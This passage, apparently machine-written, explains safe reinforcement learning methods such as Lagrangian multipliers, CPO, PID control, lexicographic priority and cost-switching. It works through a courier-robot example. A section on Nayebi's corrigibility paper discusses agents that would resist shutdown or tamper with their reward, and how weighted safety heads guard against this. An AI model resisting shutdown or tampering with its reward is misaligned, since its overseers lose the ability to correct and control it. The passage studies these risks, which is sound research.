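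The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must allow for a range of transition probabilities, and the duality gap is positive unless that range contains only one value. Designers who want a limit to hold across several plausible environments therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

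Even with no gap, the right λ may not identify the right policy, as the courier's tie at 44.4 showed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent moves between a central state and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability. The correct weight for each region is 1, which makes all three places equally rewarding. Every policy then earns the same weighted reward, so maximising that reward does not identify the best policy.

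The same difficulty is likely to be common. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but the optimal policies for a constrained problem often all make some random choices. When they do, the best weight on safety must leave at least two policies tied for optimal.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that constrained reinforcement learning is equivalent to finding the best policy against the worst multiplier in a suitable bounded set, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit. But the convergence proof for the paper's simpler algorithm requires the objective to curve as the multiplier changes, so that each policy has a single worst multiplier. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so that proof does not cover it.

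### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

One way to recover the optimum is to save every policy that training produces and choose among them at random. The courier would need only three policies, one that takes the short route and two that take the long one. For large neural networks, storing every policy is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier λ part of the state. They sample many combinations of ordinary states and λ values, and train one policy to maximise the weighted reward for whichever λ it receives. λ does not need to follow an update rule during training. After deployment, the agent continually adjusts λ according to the costs it incurs, and the policy changes its behaviour as λ changes.

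A courier robot trained this way would switch routes whenever λ crossed 44.4. With an update after each trip and η = 1, a collision would raise λ by 0.96 and a safe trip would lower it by 0.04, so it would take 24 safe trips to offset one collision. The multiplier tracks how far the robot has exceeded its limit, and the switching that was a nuisance during training becomes the way the robot meets that limit.

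Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability one, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far the cost of one step can be from the limit. For the courier, B is 0.96, so η = 1 guarantees an expected reward within 0.46 of the optimum, 7.33. With η = 100 the margin would be 46, which is too wide to guarantee anything useful. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare and that each batch of experience gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average performance.

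In a test of the method, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square, respectively. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements.

This finds a usable policy, but it still guarantees only a long-run average. If λ started at zero, the courier would have roughly 44 more collisions than the limit allows before it first switched to the long route. The method also depends on sensors reporting costs correctly after deployment. If the bumper sensor failed, λ would fall and the courier would return to the crowded yard.

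### Step sizes and harm during training

Under the update rule, as long as λ stays above zero, its change since the start of training equals the step size η times the accumulated cost above the limit. The excess cost accumulated by the time λ reaches the right value is therefore the rise in λ divided by η, so halving η doubles the excess.

The table applies this to a courier that starts at λ = 0 and makes 1,000 trips per update.

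| Step size η | Updates before leaving the short route | Collisions above the limit by then | Values of λ in the eventual cycle | Average reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 4,500 | 45, 44.7, 44.4 | 7.33 |
| 100 | 8 | 480 | 48, 45, 42 | 7.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 90, 60, 30 | 7.33 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 60 | 1,200, 400, 0 | 5.33 |

The later cycle only keeps the average at the limit from then on, so it never makes up for the early collisions. Very large steps lower the average reward. With η = 20,000, the first update takes λ past 600, so the robot stays at the depot for a third of the cycle.

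Starting with a higher λ avoids the early collisions but can also reduce reward. If λ started at 300 with η = 100, the courier would take the long route for 86 updates before trying the short one. If λ started at 1,000, the courier would make no deliveries for about 100 updates. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that a large starting value or step size may lead to low reward, and small ones may lead to constraint violations.

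Real training is harder than the courier example because the policy needs time to adapt to each new λ and the measured cost is noisy. Stooke and colleagues point out that proofs of convergence have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so many unsafe policies may run before the penalty takes full effect. Their safety violations are harmless in a simulator but are real collisions on a physical robot.

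### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) addresses the harm that occurs while λ is still too low. Its algorithm, CPO, checks the predicted cost of each new policy before adopting it, so it does not have to wait for accumulated violations to raise a penalty.

The prediction uses advantages. An action's reward advantage A_R is how much more future reward it brings than the current policy would earn on average from the same state, and its cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost. At update k, CPO solves

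maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The states s come from runs of the current policy π_k, while the actions a come from the candidate policy π. This lets the algorithm evaluate a candidate without running it, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the candidate's behaviour diverges from that of π_k and leads to different states. The second constraint limits that divergence. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and δ sets the size of the "trust region" within which the algorithm relies on its prediction.

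If the courier starts with a small probability of taking the short route, CPO can increase that probability in steps until the predicted cost reaches 0.04, which happens at a probability of one third. The owner can then save and deploy this single policy, without averaging over a cycle.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This worst-case bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. It still identifies what designers can control, since smaller policy changes reduce the possible violation.

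A stricter version of the update guarantees that a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it, but Achiam and colleagues found that its steps would be too small to be useful. The practical algorithm also simplifies the exact problem. *TRC* (2023) explains that it treats the reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the divergence as quadratic. According to Stooke and colleagues, each update also needs a time-consuming search for an acceptable step. CPO is still a starting point for newer methods, including *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

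### PID control of the multiplier

Another approach keeps the multiplier but makes it respond faster. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured how slow the ordinary response can be when they trained a policy and its multipliers together on the problem with two regions. One multiplier crossed the point where the policy should have changed after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during that delay, which made the next overshoot larger.

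Engineers know this pattern from thermostats and other feedback systems. Stooke and colleagues recognised the usual update as integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. That sum stays high after the agent has returned to safe behaviour, so λ continues to penalise it too heavily, then falls too far. They added two further terms from the standard PID controller, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

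λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm resets to zero if it becomes negative. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the extra penalty as soon as the violation ends. Suppose the courier gradually changes its probability p of taking the short route, raising it when λ is below 44.4 and lowering it when λ is above. Under integral control, p and λ circle around their correct values of one third and 44.4 without settling. Adding a proportional term damps the motion, so they spiral in to those values. The term cannot help a courier that jumps to the best route for each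 λ, because such a courier never settles on a mixture of routes.

The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is below the limit but rising, which helps prevent the first violation. The integral term is necessary because the proportional and derivative terms vanish once the cost settles at the limit, and the agent needs a positive penalty to keep the cost there.

Stooke and colleagues tested these changes in Safety Gym, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. In one task for the four-legged robot, cost swung repeatedly under the ordinary method at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 per episode, and proportional control damped the swings. In another test, derivative control removed the initial overshoot. Raising K_I alone also reduced the swings, but at K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With a proportional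 term, a wide range of K_I values caused neither problem.

Stooke and colleagues also corrected for the scale of the reward. If every reward became ten times larger, the courier's threshold would rise from 44.4 to 444, and λ would take ten times as long to reach it. They therefore rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Multiplying or dividing the rewards by 10 changed learning dramatically without this correction but hardly at all with it. The correction is particularly useful with learned rewards, whose scale can change when designers retrain the reward model.

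### Benchmark comparisons

Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better when Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019. This was surprising because Lagrangian methods have no guarantee at each update, and it helped make them a standard baseline. In Stooke and colleagues' tests, PID control achieved higher reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method at relatively low cost.

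These benchmarks permit frequent harm. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5 per cent of steps. The experiments show how well an algorithm controls a common cost, but provide little evidence about accidents as rare as serious road crashes.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent test of the multiplier itself. Spoor and colleagues began with four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained agents with a range of fixed weights and picked the weight at which the cost curve crossed the limit. The ordinary automatic update performed as well as that fixed weight on two tasks and better on the other two, even though the fixed weight came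 from an extensive search. They attribute the difference to the fact that learning proceeds very differently when λ changes during training.

In 2026 they expanded the study to eight tasks, adding four in which simulated walking robots must limit their speed. They tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed weight with ordinary and PID updates at two cost limits per task. With ten random seeds for each setting, the study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. The best weight varied with both the task and the limit, and results for the same weight varied widely between seeds.

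A simulated ant with a cost limit of 25 is an extreme example. The two automatic methods earned average returns of about 3,390 and 3,330, with average costs of about 28 and 19. The fixed weight had looked right on a smoothed curve but was far too strict in this new set of runs. It kept the average cost down to 0.5, but its average return was about −2,600, with a spread of nearly 6,700 between seeds.

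The best update rule differed between tasks and even between two limits on the same task. In one navigation task, none of the three met a limit of 25 on average. Spoor and colleagues also warn that a rule can meet the limit on average while some of its runs exceed it, and they raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one required in use. For the courier, this could mean training with a limit of 0.03 instead of 0.04, which would reduce reward by 0.44 per trip.

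A fair comparison of algorithms needs more than one cost limit because the slope of the trade-off between safety and return varies. On one task, lowering the limit below about 20 sharply reduced the achievable return, while raising it above 20 brought little benefit. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, including at least one in a steep part of the trade-off curve and one in a flatter part.

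Their results for PID control are less encouraging than those of Stooke and colleagues. In the 2025 version, PID updates could reduce the oscillations but needed careful tuning and did not consistently beat the ordinary method. The 2026 comparison used only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values between 0.1 and 1, so the 2026 test probably included very little proportional control. It is better evidence that PID settings do not transfer easily than that PID control does not work.

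Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow another method from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, which estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and compensates for it. Their version includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. They report reductions of up to 74 per cent in the number of safety violations, 89 per cent in their size and 67 per cent in average cost. These are best cases, so a designer can't use them to predict results on a new task.

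How much violations during training matter depends on where the training takes place. Spoor and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods aim to approach the limit eventually, and ask whether designers should instead judge them by the best policy they produce. That standard is reasonable for a courier trained in a simulator, if the owner tests the saved policy before deployment. A courier that learns in a real yard needs a safe starting policy and small updates, or another way to prevent collisions while λ is still wrong.

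## How can safety be given strict priority over the task?

A lexicographic order prevents an agent from trading any safety for task reward, which a weight or a limit would allow. It ranks options by safety and uses task reward only to break exact ties, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of words only when the first letters match. If u and v are lists of scores in order of priority, u ranks above v when it has the higher score at the first position where they differ.

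Each of the courier's options has a pair of scores, the negative of its collision probability followed by its reward. The short route scores (−0.10, 10), the long route (−0.01, 6) and the depot (0, 0). The depot has the highest first score, so the robot never makes a delivery. Choosing randomly among the options does not help, because any chance of taking a route adds some chance of a collision.

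A cost limit of zero gives the same result here, but not when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose a contract requires the courier to make a trip every day. No policy can then meet a limit of zero, so the constrained problem has no solution, while the lexicographic order still selects the long route. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends strict priority for cases like this, where designers want the safest possible policy but do not know how safe it can be.

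Strict priority also makes tiny differences in safety decisive. Suppose the courier must make its trip and can use another route with a collision probability of 0.0099 and a reward of 1. It would choose this route over the long one, giving up five-sixths of its reward to avoid one collision in 10,000 trips. It would need data from about two million trips on each route just to make the difference as large as its standard error. With less data, the estimated collision probabilities would hardly ever be equal, so noise in the estimates would determine the route and the reward would have no influence.

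Practical methods therefore treat options as tied if their costs are close. If the courier accepts any option whose cost is within 0.02 of the minimum, the depot and the long route qualify, but the short route does not. It then takes the long route and earns 6 per trip.

This slack of 0.02 applies to each option separately. If it applied to whole policies, the robot could take the short route on one trip in nine and the long route on the rest, for an average cost of 0.02 and a reward of 6.44. Slack on whole policies is a cost limit that moves with the cost of the safest achievable policy. If the depot were unavailable, the limit would rise from 0.02 to 0.03.

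### The axioms behind strict priority

The usual argument for measuring preferences with a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They assumed four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness and transitivity mean that a person can rank all lotteries consistently. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Continuity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

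*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. If preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, people can still compare lotteries by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers, and they compare the lists lexicographically.

Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Suppose this outcome is a fatal accident, and the courier's owner prefers a safe delivery to a day at the depot. A lottery between a safe delivery and a fatal accident is worse than a day at the depot if the accident has any chance of happening, and better if it has none. No such lottery is exactly as good as a day at the depot, so continuity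 fails.

They prove that the list then needs only two numbers. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the infinitely bad outcome has the utility (−1, 0). The average of the first number over a lottery is minus the probability of disaster. The courier's pairs of scores have this form if a collision is the disaster and a trip that ends in a collision earns nothing.

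To extend the result to whole runs, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future. If a safe event with reward r comes before a future worth (u₁, u₂), the run as a whole is worth

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. If the courier earns 6 today and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the week without a collision, today's delivery counts as 5.4. Earlier lexicographic methods typically discount each objective separately, without linking them in this way. Nothing after the first disaster counts in the formula, so two collisions are no worse than one. This may be appropriate for catastrophes, but it isn't for minor damage such as scuffed paintwork.

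Optimal policies are simpler under strict priority than under a cost limit. With a cost limit, the best policy may have to make random choices, and which policy is best may depend on where runs start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite, discounted problem with strict (lexicographic) priority always has a policy that makes no random choices, depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state.

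They trace the difference to independence, the condition that mixing two options with a third, in the same proportions, never reverses their order. Lexicographic orders satisfy this condition, but constrained problems violate it. With a limit of 0.04, the courier's owner ranks the long route above the short one, but ranks the one-third mixture of the two above the long route alone. Since the long route mixed with itself is still the long route, mixing both routes with it reverses their order.

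The theorem requires a discount on every objective, but the formula above does not discount the probability of disaster, so the theorem does not apply to it. Designers can make the theorem apply by discounting later disasters slightly, but this treats a late disaster as a little less bad than an early one.

Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that strict priority is appropriate only when people refuse to trade one objective for another, which they say may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. It is enough for the courier, for example, because any weight above 600 keeps it at the depot.

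### Learning algorithms for strict priority

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms. In the value-based family, the agent estimates future value separately for each objective. In each state, it first discards every action whose estimated safety is more than a tolerance τ below the best. From the remaining actions, it discards those whose estimated task value is more than τ below the best, then picks at random from the rest. One version also applies the safety filter to future actions when it updates its task estimates.

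They prove that this converges to the strict optimum in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. The smallest gap in the courier's costs is 0.01, between the depot and the long route, so a designer who sets the tolerance to 0.02 deliberately gives up the strict optimum. Designers generally can't know these gaps in advance. For any tolerance, the eventual loss of safety is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ when γ is 0.99, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. A similar bound holds for the second objective but not for lower ones.

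The policy-based family adapts the Lagrangian method. The algorithm first improves safety until it can raise it no further, and records the level reached. It then improves task reward while multipliers keep safety within a shrinking tolerance of that level. In practice, the two steps run at the same time, with faster updates for safety. The main difference from an ordinary constrained algorithm is that the algorithm finds the safety limit during training, so nobody has to choose it.

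Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms, the value-based LDQN and the policy-based LA2C and LPPO, with three constrained algorithms. They ran each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated environments. The constrained algorithms had cost limits of 10, 5 and 1 in the three environments, while the lexicographic ones minimised cost and then maximised reward.

In the first environment, the agent earned more reward for raising a pole higher on a moving cart and incurred a cost when the cart left a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms and two of the three constrained algorithms learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents trained without a safety objective, although its cart sometimes left the safe region. LA2C and LPPO reduced costs more but earned less reward.

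The second environment was a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction 10 per cent of the time. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the starting square. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms and earned the most reward.

The third environment was a busy road junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 per collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. LA2C still learned to reach its destination and, along with one constrained algorithm, earned the most reward of those trained with a safety objective. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing "gracefully", because the lexicographic algorithms still optimised the lower-priority objective. Failing this way would be dangerous in a real car, because an agent that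 cannot learn which actions are safer treats them all as about equally safe and chooses between them based on the task.

Neither family guarantees safety during learning. Offline methods learn from recorded data, so they need no new trials. *LexiSafe* (2026) orders safety and reward lexicographically in this setting.

### Problems with slack and thresholds

Designers often want more tolerance than the convergence proofs allow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to provide it. Slack is a tolerance relative to the best achievable result, such as accepting a journey 20 per cent slower than the fastest. A threshold is an absolute level beyond which improvements no longer count, such as arriving within 30 minutes. With a threshold of 0.04 collisions per trip, the depot and the long route tie on safety, so the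 courier takes the long route.

A threshold on the expected cost of a whole policy turns the lexicographic problem into a sequence of constrained problems. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the thresholds as constraints in order of importance until no policy can satisfy them all. Many learning algorithms instead apply the threshold or slack to each action in each state, which can fail badly.

In one of their mazes, the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid penalty squares. The direct path takes two steps but crosses a penalty square, while a detour that avoids penalty squares takes four. The first objective gives a reward, R, only at the goal, so an action's value is multiplied by γ for each additional step needed to get there.

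Suppose the agent allows a slack δ on the first objective. At the start, it can take the detour only if δ is at least Rγ(1 − γ²); otherwise it walks straight through the penalty square. Beside the goal, δ must be less than R(1 − γ), or the agent may wander off and never enter the goal. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, δ would have to be at least 0.171 and also less than 0.1. The two requirements are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1.

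An absolute threshold has a different problem. If designers set it at R, only the final step into the goal reaches it, so until then the agent pursues only the first objective and ignores the penalty squares.

Vamplew and colleagues showed that thresholded value learning can fail when a high-priority objective accumulates during a run, because the agent does not account for what it has already received. Safety costs usually accumulate, so *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state.

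Tercan and Prabhu adjust the policy directly instead of using action values. At each update, their algorithm works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold. It calculates the direction that would improve this objective fastest, then tilts it towards directions that also improve the more important objectives. The tilt is needed because a step of finite size can reduce those objectives even if its direction doesn't immediately worsen them.

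The method succeeded in 7 of 10 training runs on a maze where avoiding penalty squares had priority, and in 4 of 10 on a maze where reaching the goal had priority. A run counted as a success if the agent satisfied the objectives in 90 per cent of 100 test episodes. The method can therefore solve problems where thresholded value learning fails, but it is not yet reliable even in small mazes.

### Strict priority in a single score

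Some methods convert the order of priority back into a single score. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* that adding or scaling rewards does not produce strict priority, because a low-priority task with large enough rewards can still dominate. They instead add minus infinity to the score of any action that is not close to optimal for every higher-priority task, while the remaining actions keep their ordinary task scores. This gives a single reward function, but nobody can write it down before training, because the infinite penalties depend on learned estimates of the higher-priority tasks.

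*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) compresses the lower-priority value to limit its contribution, so that forbidden actions always score below the best permitted one. This requires no infinite penalties. An ordinary weighted sum can do the same if the task reward is bounded.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops such a sum for corrigibility, meaning that an agent stays open to correction and shutdown by people. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, an assistant can act without permission, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or shut itself down. It can also send the person a message. Five separate functions, called utility heads, score what happens.

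| Utility head | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down | α₁ = 4.3 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 as that changes | α₂ = 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 2.2 |
| Low impact | 0 if the assistant leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 | α₄ = 2.1 |
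| Task | Between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum of the five scores. The weights must be positive and fall from each head to the next, and they must also satisfy three weight-gap conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

The last condition covers every case only if |c_min| is the size of the mildest non-zero low-impact penalty. With B = 1 and c_min = −1, the right-hand sides for the example weights are 4.25, 2.05 and 2, so all three conditions hold.

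The first condition comes from comparing the worst case for waiting with the best case for acting. If the assistant waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, its score is 4.3 − 2.2 − 2.1 − 1 = −1.0. If it acts without permission but does everything else perfectly, its score is −4.3 + 2.2 + 1 = −1.1. Waiting still scores 0.1 higher. The other two conditions come from similar comparisons between lying and telling the truth, and between higher and lower impact.

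Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant always waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, makes only true statements and avoids any low-impact penalty. The task score then affects only which true, low-impact message the assistant sends. This gives safety very strict priority, and it relies on a person to review every action.

Giving safety strict priority also does not guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and not acting is worth −1, but the person approves everything, so a fully corrigible assistant acts even though that is more harmful. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person stops any action that looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

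### The bound on the task reward

The task reward must be bounded because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh every safety head. Suppose the weights stay the same but the task score can range from −2 to 2. The best case for acting without permission rises to −0.1, while the worst case for waiting falls to −2.0, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the task reward had no bound, no finite set of weights could provide the guarantee.

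Designers can clip a learned reward to the range from −B to B, which keeps the conditions valid even if a retrained reward model produces larger scores. But the assistant can no longer distinguish between outcomes that score above B.

The low-impact head's penalties must have a minimum size for a related reason. If the penalty for a harmful side effect is only 0.01, the head's weight must be large enough for the weighted penalty to exceed the whole range of the task reward. The table gives the levels that the weights must exceed when B and the task weight are both 1.

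| Size of mildest non-zero penalty | Low-impact weight | Truthfulness weight | Deference weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 301 |

The switch-access weight must lie between the truthfulness and deference weights. If penalties can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite weights are enough. Nayebi avoids this by assuming that penalties can take only finitely many values, and leaves continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, for future work.

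The same logic applies to the courier's weight. The courier's task reward ranges from 0 to 10 and its smallest non-zero cost is 0.01, so any weight above 10/0.01 = 1,000 is sure to put safety first. This bound is conservative, since the exact threshold is 600.

### Five heads and a single total

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all the criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of environments, and presents the separate heads as a way around this. But the assistant still maximises the expected value of a single number, the weighted total of the five heads.

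The two results are compatible because the impossibility proof relies on specific assumptions about the reward. It assumes that shutdown earns zero forever, that catastrophic states earn positive rewards, and that the agent can take an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. An agent maximising such a reward will resist shutdown whenever it expects to earn more by continuing, and will tamper with its reward whenever it can.

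The five-head total avoids the incentive to resist shutdown because it rewards waiting for a person's decision, not because it has five parts. The assistant's best policy would be the same if designers added the heads together and gave it only the total. Separate heads are still useful because designers can test and retrain each one separately.

The total does not solve the tampering problem. The one-step game has no tampering action, and the proof for longer games assumes rewards always stay within the range the heads allow. If the assistant could replace the total with a larger constant, the argument in the impossibility proof would apply to the total too.

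Nayebi's theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, because the theorem concerns only the best policies.

### Learned heads and longer tasks

In practice, designers would have to estimate most of the heads. For a language model, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to a stop token, truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents, and task success with an ordinary reward model.

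Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or incurs a low-impact penalty:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total, and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible score. The three Δ values are the safety margins:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

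Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

The example weights satisfy the gap conditions by margins of only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first factor in the bound is about 23. If each head can be wrong by 0.002, the weighted total can be wrong by 0.0252, and the bound is 2.35 even when ε_ctrl is zero. This bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. Weights of 30, 20, 12, 8 and 1 reduce the bound to 0.16. Larger weights cannot reduce it indefinitely, because they also magnify the heads' errors.

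Ordinary training also cannot demonstrate the accuracy that the bound requires. Nayebi's abstract refers to heads learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A head with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

For tasks with many steps, each safety margin must also exceed everything the assistant could gain later by behaving unsafely now. Nayebi takes this gain to be at most

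2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ)

and concludes that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1. That figure seems too generous, because it considers an increase in α₄ alone. The first three weights must all be larger than α₄, so the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, while the low-impact margin is less than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. An assistant with such a low discount factor would give a reward two steps away little more than 1 per cent of its full value.

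For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every step's reward to the same range also reduces how much the assistant can gain from a safe choice now. If each reward lies between −M and M, that gain is at most 2M. The allowance for later rewards is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M whenever γ is 1/2 or more.

The multi-step failure bound also grows rapidly with task length. For a task of T steps, it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which exceeds 400 million when T = 10 and γ = 1/9. The one-step theorem is a useful check on the weights for a single approval decision, but the multi-step version provides almost no assurance for agents that plan far ahead.

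## What decides which objective is active?

Designers can also keep the safety and task terms separate and use a selector to activate one at a time. Selectors differ mainly in when they act.

| When the selector acts | What it chooses | Part that is usually fixed | Part that is often learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each training update | Whether the update raises reward or lowers cost | A threshold on cost | An estimate of the policy's cost |
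| In each state | Whether the task policy's action goes ahead | A written specification, or a threshold on risk | An estimate of the risk |
| As the cost budget runs down | Which of several policies acts | The total budget | Estimates of future cost and reward |
| At each stage of a task | Which reward function applies | The order of the stages | The detector that reports the end of a stage |

In most designs, a person writes a simple rule for choosing the active objective, and a trained network supplies the number that the rule tests. The choice can therefore be wrong even when the rule is right, because the network's number may be wrong. Meta, for example, used a fixed rule to choose between two reward models when training Llama 2. The multipliers that algorithms adjust during training also affect which objective is active, by gradually shifting weight between objectives. Yann LeCun's proposed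 configurator would be a trained selector.

### Switching at each training update

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, replace the multiplier with a yes-or-no test. Each update of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train critics to predict the current policy's future reward and costs.
2. Use the critics to estimate the policy's expected total for each cost.
3. If every estimate is within its limit d plus a tolerance η, save a copy of the policy and take one step that raises reward.
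4. Otherwise, pick any cost that is too high and take one step that lowers it, ignoring reward.

After T updates, the algorithm returns one of the saved policies at random.

Suppose the courier gives each option a score w and chooses it with probability proportional to e^w. Under the update rule that Xu and colleagues analyse, a reward step adds α times each option's reward to its score, and a cost step subtracts α times its cost. A reward step therefore raises the short route's score by 4α relative to the long route's, while a cost step lowers it by 0.09α. Once the courier reaches its limit, it needs about 44.4 cost steps to offset each reward step. This ratio equals the correct multiplier.

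With α = 0.1 and no tolerance, one reward step at the limit raises the probability of the short route from 33 to 43 per cent, and about 44 cost steps bring it back down. The courier is over its limit for nearly all of that time, but the algorithm saves only policies that pass the test. An optimiser that makes every policy change the same size would alternate more evenly between reward and cost steps.

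Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average reward of the saved policies falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 · √T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The same expression bounds the average cost above the limit. The policy can start outside the limit, but the tolerance has to shrink at the same rate as the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many updates, each with about four times as much critic training, so the total work rises roughly sixteenfold.

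That result covers problems small enough to store a score for every state and action. For a two-layer neural network, the bound has an extra term proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving this term takes a network 256 times as wide. The proof also assumes that a very wide network of this type could represent the true future rewards and costs. The proof supports the switching rule in principle but gives little idea of how well a practical network will perform.

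Xu and colleagues compared their algorithm with an ordinary multiplier method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. Across ten runs, their algorithm kept costs almost exactly at the limits. The multiplier method enforced the limits too strictly or too loosely and earned less reward, even with its best step size. They did not test PID control, which Stooke and colleagues designed to correct the same slow response.

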